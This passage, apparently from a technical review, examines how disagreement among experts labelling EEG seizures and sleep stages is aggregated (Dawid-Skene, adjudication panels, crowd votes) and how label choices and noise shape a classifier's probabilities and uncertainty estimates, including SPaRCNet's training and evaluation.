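2. Estimate the error rates, treating each segment as partly a seizure and partly not. The starting values add up to four seizures. Reader A said "yes" to segments 1 to 4, whose values add up to 3, so A catches 3/4 of seizures. The remaining parts of those segments add up to 1 out of 4 non-seizures, so A's false positive rate is 25%. Reader B's rates are the same. Readers C and D each catch 62.5% of seizures, with a false positive rate of 37.5%.
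3. Estimate the true labels again, using these rates. A "yes" from A or B multiplies the odds of a seizure by 0.75/0.25, or 3, and a "no" divides them by 3. For C and D the factor is 0.625/0.375, or 1.67. Seizures make up half of the segments, so the odds for segment 4 start at 1 and become 3 × 3 / (1.67 × 1.67), or 3.24, which is a probability of 0.76.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

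With any number of classes, step 3 uses the formula

P(true class is *k*, given the votes) ∝ π_k × θ₁(*k*, *y*₁) × θ₂(*k*, *y*₂) × …,

where π_k is the estimated frequency of class *k*, *y*ⱼ is reader *j*'s vote, and θⱼ(*k*, *y*ⱼ) is the probability that reader *j* gives this label when the true class is *k*. The results for all classes are then scaled to add up to 1.

A plain majority vote cannot decide segments 4 and 5, but after a third round the method gives a label for each with a probability above 99.9%. By then, its estimates of accuracy are nearly perfect for readers A and B and little better than chance for C and D. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, point out that this procedure often estimates error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely believable. Their software avoids this by starting with a weak assumption about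 each reader, roughly equivalent to having seen eight earlier ratings for each true class, 60% of them correct. A reader who then labelled four out of four known seizures correctly would get an estimate of (4.8 + 4) / (8 + 4), or 73%, instead of 100%.

An error matrix can also represent a reader's threshold for calling a seizure. A reader with a low threshold might label 95% of seizures and 40% of other segments as seizures. A "seizure" label from this reader multiplies the odds of a seizure by only 2.4, while a "no seizure" label divides them by 12. A single weight for each reader would have to treat both labels as equally informative.

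The Dawid-Skene method can work well when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports simulations in which three to seven annotators labelled each item, and the method recovered the true label 6 to 7 percentage points more often than a majority vote. When the simulations included no "adversarial" annotators, the difference was 3 to 3.5 points. The simulated annotators voted independently and every item had one true label, so the gain with EEG readers would probably be smaller.

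### When agreement looks like skill

In the example, the only evidence that A and B are skilled is that they always voted alike, whereas C and D each agreed with every other reader exactly half the time. If A and B vote alike out of a habit they learned from the same teacher, the method wrongly treats that habit as accuracy and uses their votes to decide every segment.

The reason is clearest with three readers. Let *J* be a reader's true positive rate minus their false positive rate, and π the frequency of seizures. If the readers err independently, the covariance between A's and B's answers, which measures how far they vary together, is

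cov(A, B) = π(1 − π) *J*_A *J*_B.

Combining the three pairs gives

*J*_A² = cov(A, B) × cov(A, C) / [π(1 − π) × cov(B, C)].

If A and B also share some mistakes, cov(A, B) rises, which increases the estimated skill of both. The formula for C has cov(A, B) in the denominator, so C looks worse, even if C is the best of the three. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives exact formulas for three medical tests and concludes that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when errors are not independent. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) describes models that include the dependence between tests.

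### When no reader is wrong

The Dawid-Skene method also assumes that every segment has one true class, so any disagreement means someone made a mistake. This is reasonable if a hidden fact exists, such as whether a patient has epilepsy, but much less so for a pattern halfway between periodic discharges and a seizure, which two competent readers can label differently without either being wrong.

Suppose 60% of competent readers would call a segment a seizure. Suppose also that the method has estimated from other segments that each reader catches 75% of seizures and has a false positive rate of 25%. If half of all segments are seizures, a vote of six to four gives odds of 3², or 9 to 1, that this segment is a seizure. A vote of 18 to 12 gives odds of 3⁶, or 729 to 1, and a vote of 60 to 40 gives odds of more than three billion to one. The experts are equally divided in all three cases, but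 the odds grow because the method treats each vote as further evidence about a single correct answer.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, observed this with real, non-medical votes. In two datasets, 58 to 123 people judged each item safe or unsafe. Kohli applied the Dawid-Skene method to samples of 3 to 20 votes per item. The method assigned a probability above 99% to one answer for 92% of items in one dataset and 98% in the other. It also estimated that raters recognised a truly safe item only 50% to 61% of the time, which amounts to treating people who disagreed with the majority as incompetent.

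With ten votes per item in the more complete dataset, the method's estimates were about 13 times further from the full panel's vote shares than the raw shares of the same ten votes. Distance was measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises a near-zero probability for an answer that people chose. Kohli acknowledges that this comparison assumes the vote shares are the right target. If each item has one true answer, the method should depart from them.

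A similar problem appears in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which compares statistical models of human labelling. Under a model that assumes one shared truth, ambiguous items were about nine times as likely to count as mislabelled. However, the measure of ambiguity came from the same labels, which explains part of this result.

One extension, called GLAD, gives each item its own difficulty. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains, it sets the probability that a reader labels an item correctly at

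1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)),

where α is the reader's ability and β is how easy the item is. A reader with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with β = 1, but only 60% of the time if β is 0.2. Hard items therefore need more votes before the model becomes confident. But the model still assumes that each has a correct label, and 60 votes to 40 from such readers would yield odds of nearly 3,000 to one even on the harder item.

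For EEG labels, these methods seem most useful for finding careless readers or unusual thresholds. Their output should not replace the votes. The methods require a record of which reader cast each vote, so others cannot apply them later if only vote totals are published.

### Asking the experts to discuss it

Experts who disagree can also explain their reasons to one another. This may settle disputes that arose because someone overlooked a wave or used an unsuitable display. The disputes that remain are more likely to reflect real ambiguity.

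In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues first tried this in person. Three sleep technologists independently scored 1,920 epochs and disagreed on 29% of them. They then discussed 30 of the disputed epochs, with no time limit and the option of declaring an epoch impossible to resolve. They reached a unanimous decision on all 30 without using that option.

The decisions often differed from the earlier majority labels, with a kappa of only 0.54. One technologist's original answers agreed with the decisions no better than chance (kappa 0.02), compared with kappas of 0.63 and 0.50 for the other two. We can't tell whether the discussion corrected that technologist's mistakes or the other two were more persuasive. The scoring of one epoch can also depend on the stage before it, so in three of the 30 cases, settling a dispute about an earlier epoch settled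 the later one too.

The larger study, with 12 panels, took place online. Schaekermann and colleagues hid the participants' identities because they had noticed a bias during in-person sessions towards the most dominant experts and those who seemed most experienced. The three members of each panel scored a whole night independently, then took turns to review every epoch on which they had disagreed. They saw one another's current votes and earlier reasons before choosing a stage again. For each choice, they had to cite at least one of 36 rules adapted from the scoring manual and indicate how well the epoch met the rule's conditions.

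The panels initially disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 epochs (44%). After each member had done one review, the panels had settled 2,876 of these disputes, leaving 37% (1,667) unresolved. Unanimous agreement rose from 56% to 84% of all epochs. *Capturing Expert Arguments from Medical Adjudication Discussions in a Machine-readable Format* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) had reported similar gains in a smaller pilot, from about 66% to 83% for healthy sleepers and from 63% to 86% for patients with Parkinson's disease.

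Disputes were most likely to persist when panel members disagreed about whether a particular feature, especially slow waves, was present. This is partly because the analysis counted a feature as disputed if some members mentioned it in their reasons and others did not. Members who vote for deep sleep normally cite slow waves, while those who vote for a lighter stage often don't, so a lasting dispute between those stages is counted as a dispute about slow waves.

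Other predictors do not have this problem. The odds that a dispute would persist were about 1.7 times as high for epochs in which the dominant rhythm changed a lot within the 30 seconds. They were 2.3 times as high when some members used a frequency filter and others did not, and 2.5 times as high for patients with Parkinson's disease as for healthy sleepers. The first result makes sense because an epoch can contain two sleep stages but receives only one label. A panel could fix the filter differences by sharing display settings.

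The 37% does not measure how many disputes are impossible to settle. Each member reviewed the disputed epochs only once, so the first reviewer never had a chance to answer the others' reasons. Some of the settled disputes may also have ended because a member gave in. Experts change some of their answers on a second reading anyway, and no comparison group reread the epochs without discussion.

Discussion did affect results that doctors use. The share of sleep scored as REM fell significantly, and changes for individual patients ranged from −7.5 to +1.4 percentage points. But the study had no independent measure of sleep stage, so it could not show that the figures after discussion were more accurate.

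A label agreed in discussion can hide as much as a majority label if researchers store only the final decision. If they also kept the original votes, the final votes and the reasons, they could distinguish epochs that everyone found obvious, epochs that took three rounds to settle and epochs that were never settled. The main obstacle is that a panel needs several hours of expert time to score a single night.

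### A crowd on a phone app

Kong and colleagues took the opposite approach and collected a very large number of votes, mostly from non-experts. They ran a month-long contest in 2021 on a phone app called DiagnosUs. Eight experts and 1,534 other people looked at ten-second EEG segments, each with a ten-minute spectrogram, and chose between seizure, the four seizure-like patterns and "other". More than a third of the non-experts were medical students, who gave over half of the crowd's 470,401 answers, so the participants were not typical of the public.

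An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority label from the earlier panel. By that standard, individual non-experts were right 47% of the time and individual experts 68%. When Kong and colleagues combined the non-experts' answers in a weighted vote, accuracy rose to 70%, about the same as for a weighted vote of the experts. Matching the experts took roughly 20 non-experts per segment.

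| Label | Crowd's accuracy minus experts', both by weighted vote |
|---|---|
| Generalized rhythmic delta activity | +14 points |
| Lateralized rhythmic delta activity | +10 points |
| Generalized periodic discharges | +7 points |
| Seizure | +6 points |
| Lateralized periodic discharges | −4 points |
| Other | −17 points |

Kong and colleagues credit the weighting for much of the improvement, but the formula suggests that it made little difference. They set each person's weight from 6 to 11 calibration questions, as the average accuracy over the six labels. For each label, accuracy included correctly *not* choosing it. A wrong answer is therefore a mistake for only two of the six labels, the one chosen and the one missed. If a person gets a share *e* of the calibration questions wrong, the weight is

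1 − 2*e*/6 = 1 − *e*/3.

Someone who got every question wrong still had a weight of 0.67, compared with 1 for a perfect score. Because this range is so narrow, the weighted vote must have been close to a plain majority, and the gain probably came mostly from having many voters. The main text compares the weighted vote with the average individual but not with an unweighted vote, so it doesn't show how much the weighting helped.

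The result also shows how far real voters are from Condorcet's assumptions. If 20 people were each right 47% of the time on every segment, and their errors were independent and spread evenly over the other five labels, the most popular answer would be correct well over 90% of the time. The crowd reached only 70%. Part of the shortfall comes from the reference labels, since the experts who created them matched their own majority only 68% of the time on average. But the low score for "other" suggests that participants tended to make the same mistakes, perhaps because those unfamiliar with that category preferred one of the five named patterns. Adding more voters with the same tendency would not correct these mistakes.

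The comparison with experts was also uneven, because the eight experts gave only 8,433 answers in total, so their votes often combined far fewer answers than the crowd's. This may be why voting improved the experts' accuracy by only about one point. Two of the authors also work for the company behind the app and own shares in it.

Participants saw the reference answer immediately after each response. This probably taught them to predict how the earlier panel would vote, although the estimated effect of practice was small. Such a crowd may help researchers who want more labels in that panel's style, but it would need feedback from existing expert labels. It would also learn the experts' thresholds and repeat their shared mistakes. Kong and colleagues warn that adding raters does not remove bias from the reference labels.

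## How does disagreement pass into a model's probabilities?

A model learns from labels, so what its probabilities mean depends on how researchers produced those labels. Suppose 60% of a large pool of experts would call a certain kind of segment a seizure. A well-trained model could correctly give such segments a probability of 0.60, 0.73 or nearly 1, depending on how researchers turned the experts' opinions into labels.

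### What training aims at

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty based on the probability the model gives to each segment's label. If the model gives "seizure" a probability of *q*, the penalty is −ln *q* when the label is "seizure" and −ln(1 − *q*) when it is not. The penalty is therefore large when a confident prediction doesn't match the label. With *q* = 0.9, it is 0.1 if the label is "seizure" and 2.3 if it isn't.

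Now take many segments that the model cannot tell apart, a share *p* of which carry the label "seizure". The average penalty is

*L*(*q*) = −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

If a share *p* of similar segments carry the label and the model gives the label probability *q*, the slope of the average penalty with respect to *q* is −*p*/*q* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only when *q* = *p*. For *p* = 0.6, the average penalty is 0.67 at *q* = 0.6, compared with 0.69 at *q* = 0.5 and 0.98 at *q* = 0.9. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the ideal output is therefore the share of similar segments that carry the label.

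If one randomly drawn expert labels each segment, that share is the vote share. Soft labels lead to the same output, because the penalty for a soft label equals the average penalty over the individual votes, but they vary less by chance. When *p* is 0.6, a single vote has a variance of 0.24 and the share among ten independent votes has a variance of 0.024, so the model needs fewer segments with soft labels to get close to 0.6.

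### Majority labels

If each label is the majority vote of *K* randomly drawn experts, the model's ideal output is the probability that more than half of them say "seizure". Condorcet's formula gives this probability, where *p* is now the vote share instead of a reader's chance of being right.

| Share of the pool that says "seizure" | 1 expert | Majority of 3 | Majority of 9 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
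| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | Under 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

As the panel grows, outputs above 0.5 tend to 1 and those below 0.5 tend to 0. An output of 0.73 correctly predicts how often a new panel of nine would have a majority for "seizure", but it is not the chance that the next neurologist will say "seizure".

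Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, prove a version of this result for a simple model in which all labellers apply the same linear rule and vote independently. Training on every vote recovers the correct log-odds (the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*)), while training on the majority of *m* votes inflates them by a factor proportional to √*m*. Similarly, the formula behind the table multiplies the log-odds by about 2.5 for nine experts and 4 for 25 when the experts are almost evenly split on a segment.

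Majority labels can still be the safer choice for someone who needs only a yes or no. Taking the majority does not move the boundary between "yes" and "no", and Cheng and colleagues show that majority labels are more robust when the model's assumptions about how labellers respond to the evidence are wrong. In that situation, collecting more votes per segment still helps a model trained on majorities to locate the boundary, but no longer helps one trained on all the votes. Experiments are needed to show whether training on all the votes improves the probabilities in practice.

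The table assumes a fresh draw of experts for every segment. Suppose instead that the same three experts label everything, and that they call a segment a seizure when the evidence exceeds 2, 5 and 8 respectively on a ten-point scale. If they apply these thresholds consistently, the majority label is "seizure" whenever the evidence exceeds 5. The ideal output therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at 5, although one of the three experts disagrees with the label between 2 and 8. More data from the same panel would only make the model's jump sharper. If the researchers had kept the vote shares instead of the majority label, the ideal output would have risen in steps from 0 to 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

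A single reader who labels a whole dataset also produces a jump, at that reader's own threshold, but real readers waver, so the jump becomes a slope. With one label per segment, the ideal output depends on whether one reader labelled everything or the reader changed from segment to segment. In the earlier example, with a threshold spread of 1 and noise of 0.5, a segment half a unit above the mean threshold had a vote share of 0.67. If one reader with an average threshold labelled everything, the ideal output for that segment would be 0.84. Most large datasets probably fall between these two cases. In the 50,697-segment seizure study, some experts labelled about a thousand segments and others more than 45,000, so a few people's thresholds had much more influence than the rest.

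### Errors in one direction

So far, *p* has been a share of opinions. For questions with a hidden true answer, let *p* be the probability that the segment really is a seizure, and suppose that readers make mistakes at fixed rates. The probability that a segment carries the label "seizure" is then

*p*′ = (1 − miss rate) × *p* + (false-alarm rate) × (1 − *p*).

A model trained on these labels learns to estimate *p*′. If readers miss 40% of seizures and raise a false alarm on 5% of other segments, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.55. Even a certain seizure gets only 0.60. Someone who acts on outputs above 0.5 would unknowingly require a true probability of at least 0.82.

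Errors that are equally common in both directions do less damage to decisions. If readers mislabel 20% of seizures and 20% of other segments, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74, but 0.5 stays at 0.5. The model's probabilities are too close to 0.5 but remain on the correct side of it.

One-sided errors are hard to notice because the test labels usually come from the same kind of reader as the training labels. For example, a model might give a seizure probability of 0.545 to each of 1,000 segments whose true probability is 0.9. If readers correctly label 540 of the 900 seizures and add 5 false alarms, 545 segments are labelled as seizures. The model's predictions match this frequency exactly, so its measured calibration error is zero, although 900 of the segments are seizures. A model that correctly gave 0.9 would look badly overconfident, and recalibrating it on these labels would make it worse.

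Researchers in medical imaging face the same problem. *A Conformal Prediction Score that is Robust to Label Noise* (2024) describes calibration methods as highly susceptible to label noise. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) proposes a correction that uses noisy validation labels and reports results comparable to calibration on clean ones. But any such correction requires a way to find out how noisy the labels are.

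### Why one label per segment is not enough

The labels alone are often not enough to work out the error rates. With more than two classes, the relation above becomes a matrix equation, in which an error matrix turns the true class probabilities into label probabilities. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) explains that many combinations of error matrix and true probabilities fit the same labels. For example, if a model's outputs range from 0.05 to 0.60, readers may be missing 40% of clear seizures, or the segments may be truly ambiguous and the readers may be making no mistakes.

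That paper avoids the problem by assuming that each class includes some segments that certainly belong to it. The highest output, 0.60, must then come from a segment that is certainly a seizure, so the miss rate is 40%. The assumption seems reasonable for textbook seizures but less so for the patterns on the continuum.

A second label for each segment helps distinguish two situations in which 60% of single labels are "seizure". In the first, readers always agree, but the model lacks the evidence they used, such as a longer stretch of EEG. In the second, readers split 60 to 40 on every segment.

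| | Both readers say "seizure" | Readers differ | Neither says "seizure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers agree, but the model lacks their evidence | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Every segment divides readers 60 to 40 | 36% | 48% | 16% |

A model trained on one label per segment would output 0.60 in both situations. With two labels per segment, we could see that the remedy in the first situation is a longer recording. In the second, we would still not know whether the dissenting 40% are wrong.

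If every segment has one true class, more labels can in principle settle this too. According to a theorem in *InstanT* (2023), three labels per case are necessary and sufficient to identify the error rates for that case, as long as each label is informative. Roughly, this means that a reader's answers must depend on the true class in a way that distinguishes all the classes. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) drops that condition and derives a stricter requirement. Neither result helps if a segment has no single true class, because error rates are then undefined.

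The formula for *p*′ also assumes that readers miss every seizure equally often. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) calls this kind of assumption the most widely used, and replaces it with an error matrix that differs from case to case. EEG labels need this more general version because readers overlook short or faint seizures far more often than long ones.

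### Dividing the doubt into two kinds

van Gorp, Huijben and colleagues (2022), in *Certainty about uncertainty in sleep staging*, propose the distinction between data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty as a framework for sleep scoring, and apply it to human scorers as well as models. Doubt can change category on its way from the reader to the model. Suppose inexperienced scorers confuse two sleep stages because nobody has taught them the difference. For the scorers this is knowledge uncertainty, which a course could remove. In the training labels, however, it looks like randomness, and no number of extra nights scored by the same people would make it go away. A model trained on those nights will therefore express it as data uncertainty. An editorial on the framework, *Automated sleep staging algorithms*, raises a related question, whether automatic sleep staging has stopped improving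 because of how humans determine the correct answer.

To estimate the two kinds, researchers usually train an ensemble, which is a set of *M* models that differ in, for example, their random starting values. If model *m* outputs the probabilities *p*ₘ, *p̄* is their average and *H* is entropy, then

*H*(*p̄*) = (1/*M*) Σ *H*(*p*ₘ) + [*H*(*p̄*) − (1/*M*) Σ *H*(*p*ₘ)].

The left side is the predictive uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models, which counts as data uncertainty. The bracketed term is the remainder, which counts as knowledge uncertainty. For the earlier pair of models that gave a segment probabilities of 99% and 1%, the two terms were 0.08 and 0.92 bits, respectively.

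Label noise mostly shows up as data uncertainty because all the models learn from the same labels. With the one-sided errors above, every model in a well-trained ensemble assigns a probability of about 0.55 to a segment whose true probability is 0.9. The models agree, so knowledge uncertainty is close to zero and data uncertainty is 0.99 bits, whereas the entropy of the true probability is only 0.47 bits. The other 0.52 bits count as data uncertainty even though they come from mistakes that better readers could have avoided.

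Majority labels instead remove real disagreement from the data term. The next table shows what an ideal ensemble would output for a segment that 60% of experts call a seizure.

| Source of the labels | Ideal output | Data uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| One random expert, or vote shares | 0.60 | 0.97 bits |
| Majority of 3 random experts | 0.65 | 0.94 bits |
| Majority of 9 random experts | 0.73 | 0.84 bits |
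| Majority of 25 random experts | 0.85 | 0.62 bits |
| Fixed panel with fixed thresholds | 0 or 1 | 0 bits |

"Data uncertainty" therefore depends on the recording, who labelled it and how researchers combined the votes, so the name is misleading if taken to describe only the recording.

### Does the division work in practice?

De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024, revised February 2026) ran the most direct test in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They varied one kind of uncertainty at a time and checked whether only the matching estimate changed. They varied knowledge uncertainty by training models on 1% to 100% of the data, and data uncertainty by shuffling 0% to 100% of the training labels. They used two image datasets, a table of wine measurements and an EEG dataset in which nine people imagined one of four movements.

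Shuffling labels raised the data uncertainty estimate almost exactly as it should. With the entropy formula, the knowledge uncertainty estimate stayed fairly steady, which supports the argument that random label noise counts mostly as data uncertainty. In the other experiment, adding training data should have left the data uncertainty estimate unchanged, but it rose on the images in de Jong and colleagues' main example. A likely reason is that models trained on few examples tend to be individually overconfident, so much of the uncertainty appears as disagreement between them.

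de Jong and colleagues summarise both experiments in an error score, where 0 means perfect separation. The score averages four gaps between the correlations they observed and the ones they wanted. A method that simply reported the total uncertainty twice, under two names, could have correlations of 1 throughout. Two of those are right and two are wrong, so it would score 0.5. On the EEG data, ensembles using the entropy formula scored 0.53, so they did no better than this. Only one of the eight combinations of methods scored below 0.5 on EEG, at 0.45. The labels in this dataset came from arrows on a screen, not from clinicians, so it can't tell us how the methods would handle expert disagreement. But the result is discouraging for small, noisy EEG datasets.

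An earlier paper, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), reached a similar conclusion in a different way. It found that the two estimates from the entropy formula rose and fell together on a large image dataset, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 for all twelve methods tested. de Jong and colleagues object that a high correlation alone does not prove failure, since rare images may be both ambiguous and unfamiliar. Mucsányi and colleagues had already estimated, using a different formula, that such overlap could explain a correlation of at most 0.45.

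They also compared the models' uncertainty with how much human annotators disagreed about each image. For nearly all methods, the correlation was between 0.37 and 0.46, so a model's uncertainty was only a rough guide to which images were disputed. Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of data uncertainty because, as de Jong and colleagues point out, people may disagree when the decisive feature is present but hard to find. The same can happen with an EEG when only some readers notice that a rhythm evolves.

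When de Jong and colleagues started training from networks pretrained on another image dataset, the error score rose from 0.33 to 0.55, and the two estimates became almost indistinguishable. Toure and Stephens (2026) independently report the same problem in *Not Just How Much, But Where*. Their proposed measure of knowledge uncertainty reacts less to random label noise than the entropy formula does, but both measures became much less reliable in pretrained networks.

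Poor recordings make data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty even harder to separate. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) notes that lower image quality hides information, which is data uncertainty. But the lower quality also makes the image unlike the training data, so the programs in an ensemble may disagree more, which counts as knowledge uncertainty. Muscle artefact in an EEG could well have both effects.

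Some newer methods learn the two kinds of uncertainty separately instead of splitting one number. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) estimates knowledge uncertainty from variation across an ensemble and data uncertainty from a separately learned measure of ambiguity. As intended, the first tracked the model's errors and the second did not. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling*, Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026) train one ensemble on single labels to estimate knowledge uncertainty, then fine-tune a copy on the experts' votes to estimate data uncertainty. They add the two estimates and check whether cases with a high total are the ones the model gets wrong. This check can show that the total is useful, but not that each part measures the kind of uncertainty it is meant to.

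In sleep research, the source of a model's uncertainty is often unclear. *Hypnogram and Hypnodensity Analysis of REM Sleep Behaviour Disorder* applied automatic sleep staging to patients who lack the normal muscle relaxation of REM sleep. The models spread their probabilities over more stages for these patients than for people with sleep apnoea, especially during REM sleep. The researchers could not establish whether the wider spread reflects the patients' sleep or a limitation of the models.

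A second, independent signal might help to show whether scorers disagree because the sleep itself is ambiguous or because they scored it carelessly. *Overview of the hypnodensity approach to scoring sleep* compares the votes of 12 scorers with stage probabilities that a program calculated from heart and breathing signals alone. In the two nights it shows, the share of votes for each stage looks much like the calculated probability. This suggests that some of the disagreement reflects sleep that was between two stages, since careless scoring would not affect the patient's heartbeat.

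### Memorised labels

The derivation of the ideal output assumed many segments that the model cannot tell apart. In practice every segment is different, and each ten-second segment in the seizure study contains 32,000 numbers. A large network has enough adjustable parameters to fit each segment's label separately. For a single segment labelled "seizure", the penalty is lowest at *q* = 1, whatever share of experts would have agreed. The network can therefore reduce its average penalty on segments with a vote share of 0.6 from 0.67 to zero by reproducing every label.

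Large networks can fit even random labels. They usually learn patterns that many segments share before they learn the exceptions, so a common precaution is to stop training once the penalty on held-out segments begins to rise. If training continues, the network reproduces accidental votes and wrong labels with full confidence, and its outputs for new segments tend to be too extreme.

Copying labels from one segment to its neighbours may make this worse. When researchers extended 9,129 expert-labelled segments to 71,982, each vote covered about eight similar segments on average. If a vote had an unusual majority by chance, the network would train on the same answer about eight times and could easily learn it as a pattern.

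Memorising also makes it harder to separate data uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty. If all the models in an ensemble memorise the same training labels, they show almost no uncertainty of either kind on the training segments, including disputed ones. On new segments, the memorised labels may affect each model differently, so some of the label noise appears as knowledge uncertainty. *U-PASS* (2023), a method for sleep staging, avoids part of the problem by recording the model's outputs during training. It uses them to sort the training segments into those with high data uncertainty and those whose predictions keep changing.

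### Random flips and real mistakes

In *Automated interictal epileptic spike detection from simple and noisy annotations*, Mouches, Jung and colleagues (2025) measured how much wrong labels harm a detector of epileptic spikes. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields from the brain's electrical activity. They cut the recordings into 200-millisecond windows and trained two small networks on recordings from 59 patients to recognise windows with a spike. For the test, one expert labelled the recordings of ten other patients from scratch.

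In one experiment, researchers deliberately reversed a set share of the training labels and retrained both networks, three times for each share. They defined the share relative to the number of spikes, so at 10%, one in ten spike windows lost its label and an equal number of spike-free windows gained one. Only about 2% of windows contained a spike, so this changed roughly 0.4% of all labels. Even so, both networks' performance dropped sharply once the share exceeded 10%.

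With unlimited data, such flips should do little harm to a detector. As long as the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to less than 1, *p*′ rises with *p*, so the windows most likely to contain a spike would still rank highest. The sharp drop is therefore probably due to the small number of training spikes, though a fixed cut-off could also contribute. The experiment can't show how the flips affected the networks' probabilities, because Mouches and colleagues gave spike windows extra weight during training. For example, if spike windows have 49 times the weight of other windows, the ideal output for a window with a 2% chance of containing a spike is 0.5.

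The training labels also contained real mistakes. Three experts reviewed them with the help of a network's suggestions and rejected 1,229 of the 3,323 original spikes, or 37%. They also added 2,570 spikes, so the original labels had lacked more than half of the final 4,664. Yet retraining on the corrected labels did not noticeably improve the networks, apart from a slight upward trend in the share of spikes they detected. Randomly flipping labels at a 37% level, by contrast, made the networks clearly worse.

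Mouches and colleagues conclude that the original errors were not random and that the false spikes often resembled real ones. This is plausible, since the first readers were looking for each patient's tall, typical spikes and had no reason to mark every small one. But the corrected labels may contain new mistakes, because the reviewers could have accepted some of the network's false suggestions. The same neurologist had trained all three reviewers, and one of them labelled the test recordings, so a habit they shared would not lower the test score.

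Random and patterned mistakes also affect a model's probabilities differently. Suppose readers miss 30 of 100 seizures. If they miss them at random and raise no false alarms, an ideal model gives every seizure a probability of 0.7, with 0.88 bits of data uncertainty. If they always miss the 30 faintest, the model gives those a probability of 0 and the other 70 a probability of 1, with no data uncertainty. Lowering the cut-off below 0.7 would therefore recover the missed seizures only if the misses were random.

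## Does training on all the votes give better probabilities?

In theory, a model trained on vote shares should give probabilities that match how experts split, while training on majority labels pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. Experiments on photographs, text and sleep recordings largely support this, and most also show a small gain in accuracy. The evidence is weaker for seizures and seizure-like patterns, because the researchers who built the best-known models used one kind of label and did not test the other.

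### How SPaRCNet learned from its labels

In 2023, Jing and colleagues published SPaRCNet, a neural network that gives each ten-second segment a probability for each of the six classes. Its training data contained three kinds of label.

| Kind of label | Training segments | Origin of the label | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many votes | 36,242 | At least ten of 20 experts | Majority label |
| Fewer votes | 111,095 | At least three raters, not all of them specialists | Majority label |
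| Inferred votes | 103,818 | Mostly each expert's labels for similar segments | Soft label |

The last two rows cover largely the same segments with different labels. To infer votes, the researchers trained a network on the many-vote segments and used it to arrange all the segments on a map, with similar ones close together. If an expert had not labelled a segment, they copied that expert's label from the nearest segment on the map that the expert had labelled. They did this for all 20 experts, added the real votes and converted the totals into vote shares. They then trained a second network, SPaRCNet, on the fewer-vote and inferred labels, and finished its training on the many-vote segments.

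The supplement, *Development of Expert-level Classification of Seizures and Other Highly Epileptiform Brain Activity*, explains why the training mixed majority labels with soft labels. The researchers defined the correct answer as the experts' consensus, so they expected a model trained on majority labels to predict it more accurately. They used soft labels for the inferred votes because the inference was uncertain. The inferred labels also contain some real disagreement, since experts with different thresholds label neighbouring segments differently. But when six of ten experts actually voted "seizure" and four did not, the training target was "seizure" with probability 1, and the network was trained on labels of this kind last. This choice is defensible for a model that only has to pick a class but doubtful for the model's probabilities, and the supplement supports it with an argument but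 no experiment.

The researchers obtained 71,982 segments by copying labels from 9,129 segments. The 36,242 many-vote segments are about half of these, and the other half became the test set. To decide how far to copy each label, the researchers used a program that detected sudden changes in the signal's total power. A rhythm that changed shape but not power could therefore keep a label that no longer fitted it. Any error in an original label was also repeated in all its copies.

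Copied labels also affect the test. Only 549 of the 35,740 test segments were seizures. If each seizure label covered about eight segments, the average, the experts had judged only about 70 of the 549. No patient appeared in both training and test data, so the network could not score well just by recognising a patient. But where a wrong label had been copied across a stretch of recording, a model that reproduced it would be marked correct on every segment.

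The "other" category also covers segments too noisy to classify, so an output of 0.9 for "other" does not mean that the EEG is free of the five patterns.

### SPaRCNet against 20 experts

Jing and colleagues scored each expert against the majority vote of the other 19 and compared the result with the model's ROC curve. An expert falls below the curve if the model, at some cut-off, has the same false positive rate and a higher true positive rate. Jing and colleagues made the same comparison with precision-recall curves, which plot precision against the true positive rate.

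| Class | Experts below the ROC curve | Experts below the precision-recall curve | Experts with a worse calibration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 45% | 50% | 95% |
| Lateralized periodic discharges | 20% | 35% | 100% |
| Generalized periodic discharges | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Lateralized rhythmic delta activity | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| Generalized rhythmic delta activity | 55% | 70% | 100% |
| Other | 40% | 45% | 80% |

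By the first two measures, SPaRCNet performed roughly like a typical expert, though it was better than most at identifying rhythmic delta activity and worse than most at identifying lateralized periodic discharges. The paper calls the model "noninferior" if the lower end of the confidence interval is above 20% of experts, a lenient standard. The experts also agreed poorly on seizures, the rarest class. On average, they caught 52% of the seizures in the test data, and only 17% of their "seizure" labels matched the majority of their colleagues.

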